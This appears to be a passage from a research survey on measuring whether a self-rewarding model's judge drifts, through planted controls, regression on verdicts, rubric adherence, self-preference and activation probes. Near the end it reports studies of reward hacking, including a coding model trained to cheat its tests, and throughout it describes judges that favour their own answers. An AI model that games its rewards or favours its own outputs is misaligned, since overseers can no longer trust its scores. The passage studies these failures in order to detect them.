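Most open-ended tasks have no single correct answer, but a developer can plant answers whose relative quality is known. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exam questions, gives its judges three such controls for each case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A developer could have each version of a self-rewarding model's judge score the same controls. If the score for repeating the facts rose from round to round, the judge would have become more lenient towards answers that add nothing.

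Planted errors can also be subtler, like the factual errors inserted into correct answers for *RM-Bench*. The judge should have to say what is wrong, because it can reject the answer for an unrelated reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore scores judges on their reasons when testing whether they can tell that a document is out of date. The main weakness of planted errors is that a person has to think of them in advance, and a model in training may produce errors that nobody thought to plant.

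Many tasks are partly checkable. For instance, a program can recompute the totals in a market report even if it cannot assess the advice. Checking the totals would show whether the judge had begun to accept wrong arithmetic, though the judge might be stricter about numbers than about advice.

The checkable part can also help stabilize training. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long run but gave the judge the correct answer for 10% of the training questions. Accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Their logarithmic reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only about 0.1 to the reward, while a judge that has been given the correct answer and assigns a wrong one a "Yes" probability of 0.0001 imposes a penalty of about 9. The answers to these questions are no longer hidden from the judge, so an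 audit needs a separate set.

Another option is to give the judge a good example answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that models improved more when they judged their own answers with such references than without them. This works less well if good answers can differ widely. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference helped a judge when there was one acceptable answer. But on 310 summaries, a reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

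## Can the criteria a judge applies be recovered from its verdicts?

A hidden answer key can show that a judge has begun to pass more wrong answers, but not why. Those answers might be longer, more confident or better formatted. Patterns in the verdicts can help identify which features make the judge more likely to pass an answer, even without access to the model's internals. No published study appears to have tracked a judge's criteria this way through the rounds of a self-rewarding run, so most of the evidence comes from judges that were not in training.

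### Fitting weights to verdicts

The usual method describes each pair of answers, A and B, by how they differ. The correctness difference d₁ could be 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The length difference d₂ could be A's word count minus B's, in hundreds. Features such as completeness and tone need ratings from people or a frozen model. Logistic regression then finds the values of b and w that best predict the verdicts:

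P(judge prefers A) = σ( b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … )

Each w is the weight of one feature in the judge's choices, not one of the model's internal weights. If the judge always reads A first, b captures any preference for the first answer. Every version of the judge should compare the same pairs, with the same feature values, so that only its verdicts can change the result.

Suppose that between two versions of the judge, the weight on correctness falls from 2.0 to 1.4, the weight on each 100 words of length rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and b is zero. When a correct answer is compared with a wrong one that is 200 words longer, the sum inside σ falls from 2.0 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 to 1.4 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.4. The chance that the judge prefers the correct answer therefore falls from 0.83 to 0.40.

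| The correct answer is | Earlier judge prefers it | Later judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words shorter | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| the same length | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 200 words longer | 0.92 | 0.96 |

An accuracy test could miss this change. If the correct answer is 200 words longer in nine pairs out of ten and 200 words shorter in the tenth, the earlier judge's accuracy is 90.8% and the later one's is 90.5%. Similarly, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) used a related kind of regression on four real judges and found a length bias in three of them, a difference that agreement with human preferences alone can hide.

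The ratio of two weights is often more informative than either alone. If a judge only becomes more erratic, all its weights shrink in roughly the same proportion, so their ratios stay roughly the same. In the example, the number of extra words needed to offset a wrong answer fell from 1,000 to about 156, which more erratic verdicts cannot explain.

### What a judge notices and what it values

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 21 language-model judges and 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge gave an overall verdict on each pair, then compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy. The researchers asked about each attribute separately, with the answers in both orders, and kept only the comparisons that gave the same result both times.

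For 19 of the judges, weights fitted to each judge's own verdicts correctly predicted about 82% of verdicts on pairs left out of the fitting. Fitting the weights separately on two halves of the data gave similar results, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61, but it would have been about 0.94 if they had differed only through sampling error. The method is therefore precise enough to tell one judge's priorities from another's. For example, Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness, while the newer Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness.

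A lower weight on correctness can mean that the judge penalizes errors less or that it detects fewer of them. Cao and colleagues found that judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, which suggests that they mostly identified the same qualities but weighted them differently. But this figure covers only the roughly 22% of comparisons on which both judges gave stable answers. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement was about 70%. Agreement was also well below 85.9% on the attributes that matter most here, at 66% for the correctness of the final answer and 64% for factual accuracy.

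Another of their tests suggests that differences in judges' attribute comparisons matter a great deal. Replacing one judge's comparisons with another's lowered prediction accuracy from 82.2% to 73.9%, while replacing its weights lowered it only to 79.9%. This contrast is rough because the two replacements were not equally large changes.

A developer can separate the two explanations by fitting the weights twice, first with correctness taken from an answer key and then with correctness taken from each version's own assessment of the answers. If the weight on correctness falls only in the first fit, the judge has become worse at spotting errors. If it falls in both, the judge also gives less weight to the errors it does spot.

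### Features that go together

Long answers are often more complete, and strong models often write both correct and well-formatted answers. When features go together, regression struggles to tell which one the judge responds to. For a feature with standard deviation s and a correlation of r with the other features, the standard error of its weight is roughly

1 / √( n · v · s² · (1 − r²) )

where n is the number of pairs and v is the average of p(1 − p), with p the predicted chance that A wins. With 500 pairs and unrelated features that each have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for a change in weight in the example would be about 0.35. The changes of 0.6 and 0.7 would both stand out. With a correlation of 0.9, the margin would be about 0.8, and neither would.

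Choosing the pairs carefully can reduce the problem. *JudgeBench* (2024) takes both answers in each pair from the same model. Its correct answers average 562 tokens and its wrong ones 561, so a judge gains nothing by guessing that the longer answer is right. Estimating how much weight a judge gives to length still requires pairs whose answers differ in length, but the correct answer should be longer in about half of them.

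### Changing one feature at a time

A stronger test is to edit an answer so that only one feature changes, then have each version of the judge compare the original with the edited copy. If the edit adds 100 words of padding, weights of 0.2 and 0.9 predict that the padded copy will win 55% and 71% of the time. With 200 such pairs, the difference would be clear. If the padded copy wins only half the time, the regression weight probably reflects something that usually comes with length, such as detail. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), a study of how models choose among names and numbers, used pairs like these for this reason, to check its regression weights.

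Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, had a language model rewrite answers to change their formatting but keep their meaning. They measured the typical size of the change in score, and ran each judge five times on the original answers to see how much its scores varied without any rewriting. The effect of formatting was generally fairly large, but it differed considerably among the four judges. Their measure squares each change, so it doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. To detect drift towards heavy formatting, a developer would also need the average change with its sign.

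It is hard to edit one feature of an answer without changing another. For example, making the tone warmer usually takes more words. A model that does the editing may also leave traces of its own style, so it would be fairer to compare the edited answer with a version of the original that the same model rewrote without adding the feature.

### Criteria nobody thought to list

Regression and edited pairs can test only features that researchers have already thought of. They can look for others by checking what predicts the verdicts. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), a program that used only word choice or patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech predicted about 70% to 75% of judges' verdicts on mathematics answers. This doesn't prove that the judges were responding to style, because better models also have recognizable styles.

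Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, searched for features that people can name. For each of 27,734 pairs of answers, they turned both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with only a few active features, found 32 recurring kinds of difference. GPT-5.1 proposed a description of each kind from five examples, and 18 of the 32 descriptions passed when another model tested each one on 100 new pairs.

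The search found preferences that would be hard to guess. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, whereas people slightly favoured answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty. But the features explained only a small part of the verdicts. Given one pair that A won and one that A lost, a regression on the features rated an A win as more likely in the first pair 61% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Features taken from a network trained to predict the verdicts reached 81% to 84%, but at most six of those 32 features had a description that passed the test. A judge's verdicts may therefore depend largely on features that can predict them but are hard to put into words.

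The autoencoder learns from the answers, not the verdicts, so one set of features could work for every version of a self-rewarding model's judge. A feature whose weight grew from round to round would be a good candidate to test with edited pairs.

### How much does the rubric explain?

If a judge scores each criterion in its rubric as well as the whole answer, the criterion scores should largely determine the overall score. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the extent to which they do schematic adherence. They predicted the overall score from the criterion scores by regression, and measured the share of its variation that the prediction explains:

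R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

Here o is the overall score, ô is the predicted score and ō is the average overall score. The predicted score comes from the better of two regressions, one of which allowed for curved relationships and interactions between criteria. The judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, using 500 difficult questions from Arena-Hard Auto, a public benchmark.

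| Judge | Share of variation in the overall score explained by the rubric |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 39–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 10–13% |

The researchers conclude that many judges do not follow their rubrics, but the low figures could also have causes besides hidden criteria. Judges were told to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of question, so one set of weights could not fit every question perfectly. The researchers also recorded "no preference" when they could not extract a verdict from a judge's output, which weakens the link between the scores.

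A high figure doesn't prove good judging either. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a model may list reasonable criteria and then give each one whatever verdict matches its final preference. The rubric would then seem to fully explain the preference, even though the model had decided on other grounds. To prevent this, the paper uses a separate frozen model that compares the answers on one criterion at a time, without access to the other criteria or the final preference. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* reports a possible sign of the problem, since most of the five criteria had rank correlations above 0.93 with one another. Correct answers are not always concise, so scores for correctness and conciseness should differ more than that.

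Writing a criterion into a rubric does not determine how much weight a judge gives it. When Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B a rubric of the six attributes that best predicted a set of reference labels, its agreement with those labels rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the weights it gave the attributes moved slightly further from those that best fitted the labels. The numbering of a scale can also affect a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels, kept their definitions, and converted the resulting scores back to the original scale. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores agreed with the original scores no better than repeated runs agreed with each other, and usually worse.

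*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the text of a criterion alone predicts a judge's verdict on an answer better than chance. This could reflect bias, but some criteria are harder to meet, and even a perfect judge would mark more answers as failing them.

To use schematic adherence as a test for drift, a developer would have every version of the model score the same answers on each criterion and overall. Yuan and colleagues' judge gives only a total out of five, so it would need an extra prompt to score each criterion. A falling R² would suggest that the overall score depended more on something outside the rubric or had become more random. Having each version score the answers twice would help distinguish these two explanations.

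### Turning verdicts into written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) reverses Constitutional AI by turning preferences into written principles. A language model reads pairs of answers and the verdicts on them, then proposes principles that could explain those verdicts. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests the remaining ones on the data. The goal is a short list of principles that lets a model reproduce as many of the original verdicts as possible.

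Clifford, Amir and colleagues tested the method with six language models on three sets of preference data in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026). With the inferred principles in its prompt, a model reproduced 64.5% of verdicts on new pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The data came largely from people, whose choices are not fully consistent, which may explain some of the errors.

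A list of principles does not determine a verdict, which is a more serious problem for measuring drift. Applying the same principles in another way, by choosing the answer that most of them favoured, gave the same result as the first method only 73% of the time. Models also interpreted individual principles differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time, compared with 81% for one model asked twice. A refined procedure raised agreement between the two methods to 78%, but reproduced only one percentage point more of the verdicts.

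Very different lists of principles can also reproduce the same verdicts equally well. If M1's verdicts yielded one list and M3's another, the difference could be an accident of the search. It would be safer to make one list, have a frozen model decide once which answer each principle favours, and count how often each version's verdicts agree with each principle. Feedback Forensics, an online tool built on the method, makes such measurements, including how often the longer answer wins.

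### Does a judge favour its own answers?

A self-rewarding model judges only its own answers during training, so a bias towards them over other models' answers would not directly affect which ones it trains on. The bias would matter if the judge favoured whichever of its own answers was most typical of it, or if a developer used the judge to compare old and new versions of the model. This bias is hard to measure because a good model's answers should win on quality alone.

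*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures merit by the combined verdict of three other models, which it calls the gold judgment. On a sample of the comparisons, the gold judgment agreed with people 74% of the time. A judge's bias is the share of comparisons in which it picks its own answer, minus the share in which the gold judgment picks that judge's answer. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, but the gold judgment preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's bias was −2.2 percentage points. Comparing the two models' verdicts without the gold judgment would suggest self-preference, because the Llama model preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

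By this measure, small models were heavily biased and large ones were not. The bias was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. But guessing can also produce a high bias score. Llama-3.1-8B preferred its own answers to those of the 70-billion-parameter version 49.5% of the time, while the gold judgment preferred them 27.9% of the time. The 21.6-point gap could be due to favouritism or guessing. Having Llama-3.1-8B compare answers from two other models with a similar gap in quality would help to distinguish between these explanations.

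The same study made a comparison close to the one needed for a self-rewarding run. It had models judge their answers from before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The table shows how often the post-trained model's answers won.

| Model | Judged by the raw model | Gold judgment | Judged by the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
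| Gemma-2-9B | 66.4% | 83.4% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.2% | 72.5% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.3% | 78.1% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 81.5% | 70.3% |

The three judges in each row compared the same answers, so differences within a row come from the judges. Post-training made the Llama and Gemma models favour the new answers more, though only slightly for the larger Llama, and made both Qwen models favour them less. Training therefore does not always make a judge favour its own latest style. However, the raw models had two worked examples in the prompt so that they could judge, which may account for some of the differences.

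Tasks with known answers provide a more reliable measure of merit. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of its own answer were correct. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. These cases were rare because the model was usually right. They may also reflect the original mistake more than favouritism, since a model may repeat in judging an error it made in solving the problem. Having the model reason at length before its verdict reduced the bias.

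Other preferences can look like self-preference. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people did not, one answer fulfilled an inappropriate request and the other refused it. The judge's preference for refusals could therefore explain some of the gap.

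Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having models judge selections instead of generated text (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*). When the judges did not know who had made a selection, they no longer favoured their own. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. A self-rewarding model's judging prompt should therefore not mention who wrote the answer, or should at least use the same wording in every round.

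### The nearest evidence from training runs

The J-Zero results allow a rough estimate of how a judge's weights changed over ten rounds. Style favours the correct answer in RM-Bench's easy pairs and the wrong one in its hard pairs. If correctness and style each have a weight, the log-odds of a correct verdict, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy, should equal the sum of the two weights on easy pairs and the correctness weight minus the style weight on hard pairs. Chu and colleagues' reported accuracies give log-odds of 3.62 and 1.74 for the first judge and 3.37 and 2.18 for the last. The weight on style fell from about 0.94 to 0.59, while the weight on correctness barely changed, from 2.68 to 2.77. This two-weight model is too simple to fit perfectly. It predicts about 94% accuracy when both answers have the same style, but the judges reached 95.4%. Unlike a self-rewarding model,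 J-Zero's judge also never trains on its own scores.

*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) tracked self-preference over repeated rounds of revision without training. A model wrote an answer, then repeatedly criticized and revised it, keeping a revision only if it rated the new version higher. The model's bias towards its own output grew over the rounds. Because the model never changed, this growth must have come from the answers it kept.

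Existing runs may have produced the data for a direct test. Wu and colleagues collected 200 of their model's comparisons every ten steps to check them against an outside judge. One of the model's judging prompts told it not to judge writing quality. Estimating the weight of each criterion from saved comparisons could show whether writing quality influenced the verdicts at any point in training, provided that each checkpoint judged the same pairs.

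## Can the model's internal activations show the standard moving?

A judge's verdicts alone can't fully show whether it has stopped detecting errors or now gives them less weight. Asking it separately whether an answer is correct produces another verdict, which may also have drifted. Anyone with access to the weights can instead examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. No published study appears to have done this over the rounds of a self-rewarding run, so the evidence comes from judges that were not being trained and from models trained on other rewards.

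### Fitting a probe for each criterion

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of several thousand numbers for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from one such list. For correctness, it would compute

P(answer is correct) = σ( w · h + b )

h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w · h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The weights define a direction, and the probe's output depends only on how far h lies along that direction. Fitting the probe sets w and b but leaves the model unchanged.

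A developer could follow a judge's criteria like this:

1. Take anchor items with outside labels for each criterion, and split them by prompt into a fitting set and a test set.
2. Give the items to the first judge, and record its activations just before it gives each verdict.
3. Fit one probe per criterion, using only the fitting set to choose the layer.
4. Record each later version's activations on the same items, and apply the first judge's probes unchanged.
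5. Fit new probes on each later version, at the same layer and with the same items.
6. On the test set, compare the accuracy of the old and new probes with the version's own verdicts. Also compare the probes' directions.

The probe's training labels must come from people or an answer key, because a probe trained on the judge's verdicts would learn to predict those verdicts whether or not they were correct.

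Yuan and colleagues' judge writes a justification before its score. Different versions of the model write different justifications, so activations recorded just before the score would partly reflect differences in that text. A developer can instead record the activations at the end of the prompt, or give every version the same saved justification to read.

The choice of layer matters too. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study two judges as they scored news summaries. In Gemma 3, which has 62 layers, they found that the number of features tracking human ratings of coherence rose from 0 at layer 16 to 3 at layer 31 and 74 at layer 53.

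With thousands of weights and only a few hundred items, a probe can fit almost any labels, so only its accuracy on the test set counts. A probe fitted to shuffled labels should do no better there than guessing. The real probe should also beat a classifier that uses only the words in each item. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) makes this comparison for probes that detect harmful requests. It reports AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful request above a random safe one (0.5 is guessing). The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the word-based classifier's when safe and harmful requests used the same alarming words, but as little as 0.03 higher on another test set.

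### Interpreting the results

| First judge's probe | Refitted probe | Verdicts on the same items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Unchanged | No sign of drift on this criterion |
| Works | Works | Changed | The model still represents the criterion but may give it less weight |
| Fails | Works | Either | The information is still there but stored differently |
| Fails | Fails | Usually changed | The model has lost the information, or a linear probe can't read it at that layer |

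If the refitted probes become more accurate from round to round, the judge may be learning to recognize more errors, even if its verdicts have not improved.

A modest change in direction does little harm to an old probe. Suppose the activations for correct and wrong answers form two round clouds of equal size, with their centres d standard deviations apart. If training rotates the line between the centres by an angle θ, the old probe's AUC becomes

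AUC = Φ( d · cos θ / √2 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that starts at 0.93 would fall to 0.90 after a rotation of 30 degrees, 0.77 after 60 and 0.50 after 90.

AUC depends only on the order of the probe's scores. If training shifted all the activations in one direction, the old probe might label every answer correct while its AUC stayed the same. The average probe score is therefore worth recording too, but a higher average doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents more answers as correct.

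### How well old probes survive training

Several studies have tested old probes on newer versions of a model, but none of the probes concerned judging. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models to versions later trained to reason or follow instructions. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of safety probe after fine-tuning with adapters, which are small sets of added weights. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on code, using a probe that read which of several items the prompt had paired with a given name. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested probes for facts in a text as small models continued training.

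| Study | Old probe | Is the information still there? |
|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 | Yes, refitted probes did slightly better than the originals |
| Duan | AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests | Refitted probes recovered most of the loss |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 | Partly, a refitted probe reached 0.792 |
| Dingeto | Accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps | Yes, realigning the activations restored accuracy |

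An old probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a judge has lost a criterion. It is also hard to predict which probes will fail. In Duan's tests, which also included compressed models, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detected private information, but in only 8% of cases for probes related to refusing requests. The refusal probes rarely degraded even though one adapter was trained on refusals.

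Realignment can repair an old probe without new labels. Dingeto recorded activations from the earlier and later models on the same texts, then fitted a map from one to the other,

h₀ ≈ A · hₜ + c

and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This restored accuracy in all nine cases. Duan's version of the repair worked in all 111 cases that needed it. A developer who follows the procedure above already has the paired activations, because every version reads the same anchor items.

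Sometimes the information does disappear. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a model to move its activations closer to a simplified reconstruction of themselves. Even newly fitted probes lost accuracy, although the model predicted text as well as before. Normal-looking output therefore does not guarantee that a model has kept a distinction internally.

The angle between the old and new directions is less useful than accuracy. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17 to 35 degrees, but the size of the rotation did not predict how well the old probe worked. Directions unrelated to safety, such as one for the length of the request, rotated by similar amounts. A developer who reports that the "correctness direction" turned by 30 degrees should also report how far unrelated directions turned. Both versions' activations need to be on the same scale, because otherwise a few very large entries can dominate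 the angle.

### When activations hold more than the verdict

If a judge can represent a criterion but ignore it, a probe on its activations should sometimes be more accurate than its verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for such cases in 50 open-weight judges (*Opening LLM Judges*, 2026). On the hard part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better, the judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while the probes agreed 84.6%.

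Much of that gap is due to length, because always choosing the shorter answer would have been right about 80% of the time on this test. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained some information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect. On tests where length was a poor guide to which answer was better, the probes were barely more accurate than verdicts averaged across both answer orders.

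Yuan and colleagues' judge uses a rubric to score one answer at a time, and the evidence on whether reading activations helps with that format is mixed. Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage from it on two such tests, but each test had only 80 human-scored items. Haldar and colleagues used 1,600 summaries that experts had rated on four criteria. The table shows how well each judge's scores and the probes' scores agreed with those ratings on 320 held-out summaries, using Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

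| | Gemma 3, score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes did better in seven of eight cases, though the gains for relevance could be due to chance. Alpha can turn negative when a judge is much too harsh overall, so the negative values for fluency don't necessarily mean that the judges ranked fluent summaries below clumsy ones. The rubric penalized formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case, which may have lowered every score. Adjusting the judges' outputs to the expert ratings narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

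Refitting a probe to human labels limits its use for measuring drift. The probe learns how high the labels are as well as how they rank the responses, so its scores can look steady while the judge's scores grow more lenient. Probes are therefore better suited to finding distinctions the model has lost than to finding shifts in leniency.

The same study supports fitting a separate probe for each criterion. When Haldar and colleagues selected features for the same criterion on each half of the data, the two sets overlapped by 86% in Gemma and 83% in Qwen. Sets for different criteria overlapped by 62% in Gemma and 40% in Qwen.

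A probe can also detect unstable judgments. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) used activations from a single reading of two answers to predict whether swapping their order would change the verdict. On 534 JudgeBench pairs, AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across four small judges. This was 0.06 to 0.11 above a baseline that used the judge's stated confidence, its output probabilities and the answers' lengths. The probes also worked on a second test without refitting. They might give early warning of the kind of instability that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found in their Gemma judge if they were applied to successive versions of a judge. The developer would still need to swap the answers in some pairs to check that the old probe remained valid.

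### Testing whether the judge uses a criterion

A probe can detect a criterion that does not affect the verdict. For example, a judge might represent correctness because it helps to predict the next words of a solution, but base its score on tone.

A probe can also outperform the verdicts without revealing anything hidden. Suppose a judge gives "Yes, correct" a probability of 0.95 for right answers and 0.80 for wrong ones. It passes every answer, yet its output probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. Ravulapalli and Chadha make this point with a similar mathematical example. The probe should therefore be compared with the judge's output probabilities as well as its verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a suitable design. For each criterion, it compares the written verdict, a probe, and

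log P(Yes) − log P(No)

all from the same model. If this log-odds score still separates right from wrong answers, the judge may simply have become more lenient.

To find out whether a direction affects the verdict, researchers change the activations while the model is running. For a direction v of length one, steering adds some amount of it and ablation removes it:

steering: h′ = h + α · v
ablation: h′ = h − (v · h) · v

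If a judge relies on the correctness direction, steering a wrong answer's activations along that direction should make the judge more likely to pass the answer, and ablating the direction should make the judge's verdicts depend less on correctness. Doing the same with random directions of the same length should have much less effect.

A developer could repeat the test on every version, using each version's own refitted direction. The steering distance should be the average gap between correct and wrong answers in that version, so that the results are comparable across versions. Suppose steering adds 2.0 to the log-odds of a pass in the first judge and 0.8 in a later one. An answer with a 50% chance of passing would then rise to 88% in the first judge and 69% in the later one. If correctness could be read equally well from both judges' activations, this would be good evidence that correctness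 had less influence on the later judge's verdicts.

Steering alone can be misleading because it can push a model into states it would not reach by itself. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments, steering towards the right answer fixed 239 of 298 errors in an early version of Pythia-1.4B, which answered about a quarter of the questions correctly unaided. Ablating a direction that the model uses may still have no effect if the model stores the same information in other directions.

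Mukherjee and Sitaram applied such interventions to 41 judges. They found a direction for length in each judge, and removing it eliminated the preference for longer answers but did not change agreement with human labels. Disabling the components most responsible for position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen components. They conclude that these components influence verdicts, but they do not conclude that the judges used the human-preference information the probes had found.

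*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) used a steering vector at layer 14 to shift a self-preferring judge's choices between summaries towards an unbiased average. The shift occurred whether or not the judge was told which summary was its own. If self-preference grew over a self-rewarding run, a similar vector could test whether the same internal direction was responsible.

### Evidence from models in training

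In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) came closest to the procedure described here. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to write programs, with rewards from tests that it could cheat, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. At each checkpoint, they had the model assess the same set of programs and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt.

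They found directions for three parts of the assessment: whether the program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it could exploit the tests. On held-out items, the directions predicted the content of the model's written assessments with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90. The three signals appeared in the activations at about steps 22, 43 and 96, shortly before they appeared in the written assessments (steps 27, 47 and 103). Regular cheating began at about step 164.

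Between steps 40 and 200, the model learned to write cheating programs and also got better at recognizing them. At step 40, in its reasoning, it treated 82% of a fixed set of cheating programs as correct solutions. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. A self-rewarding model could likewise get better at recognizing bad answers while its own answers got worse.

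The timing is less certain than it looks because the researchers computed the directions at step 200 and applied them to earlier checkpoints. An early checkpoint could score low because it stored the same information in another direction. Refitting the directions at each checkpoint would test this. Removing all three directions lowered the cheating rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed ordinary coding accuracy (0.61 to 0.59), so the directions influenced the model's behaviour. But removing them also reduced partly honest solutions and increased ordinary failures.

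*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that some models gave the same verdict every time after reinforcement learning, yet a probe fitted before training could still distinguish the cases. This pattern would be especially interesting in a lenient judge. The rewards in this study also came from outside the model.

Other studies have tracked broader traits. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned models from three families on data with different proportions of reward hacking. The score from an activation monitor rose with that proportion, though less steadily for Qwen than for Falcon and Llama. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied persona vectors, which are activation directions that correspond to character traits, in OLMo-3-7B. Vectors extracted early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. This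 shows that some directions remain usable through much more training than a typical self-rewarding run involves, though neither study examined judging.

### Looking for changes nobody has labelled

The features that sparse autoencoders find can suggest criteria beyond the labelled ones. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on such features, so that each score can be traced to a few of them. *SAFER* (2025) identifies safety-related features in an existing reward model and tests them by altering that model's training data. *SparseRM* (2025) judges truthfulness using features from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, including one labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks".

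Reward models are convenient for this work because they compute the score from the final activations with a single list of weights. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses that list to analyse how earlier layers contribute to the score. Nadaf tested the tools on two 8-billion-parameter reward models, with about 695 answer pairs each. For a prompted judge, the nearest equivalent is the difference between the output weights for "Yes" and "No". All four studies concern judging, but none follows a model that trains on its own scores.

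Feature labels need checking, because Haldar and colleagues found that the public descriptions of Gemma's quality-related features mentioned numbers and code but not summaries. Their probes on raw activations were usually almost as accurate as their probes on selected features, so a developer who only wants to track known criteria may not need an autoencoder.

A crosscoder describes the activations of two models with one shared set of features. It can help identify which features the models share and which are new after fine-tuning (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025). *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested an improved version on 10 models, each fine-tuned to show a narrow behaviour, and found a relevant feature in all 10, compared with four to six for older crosscoders. Self-rewarding training may cause more diffuse changes, which would be harder to find.

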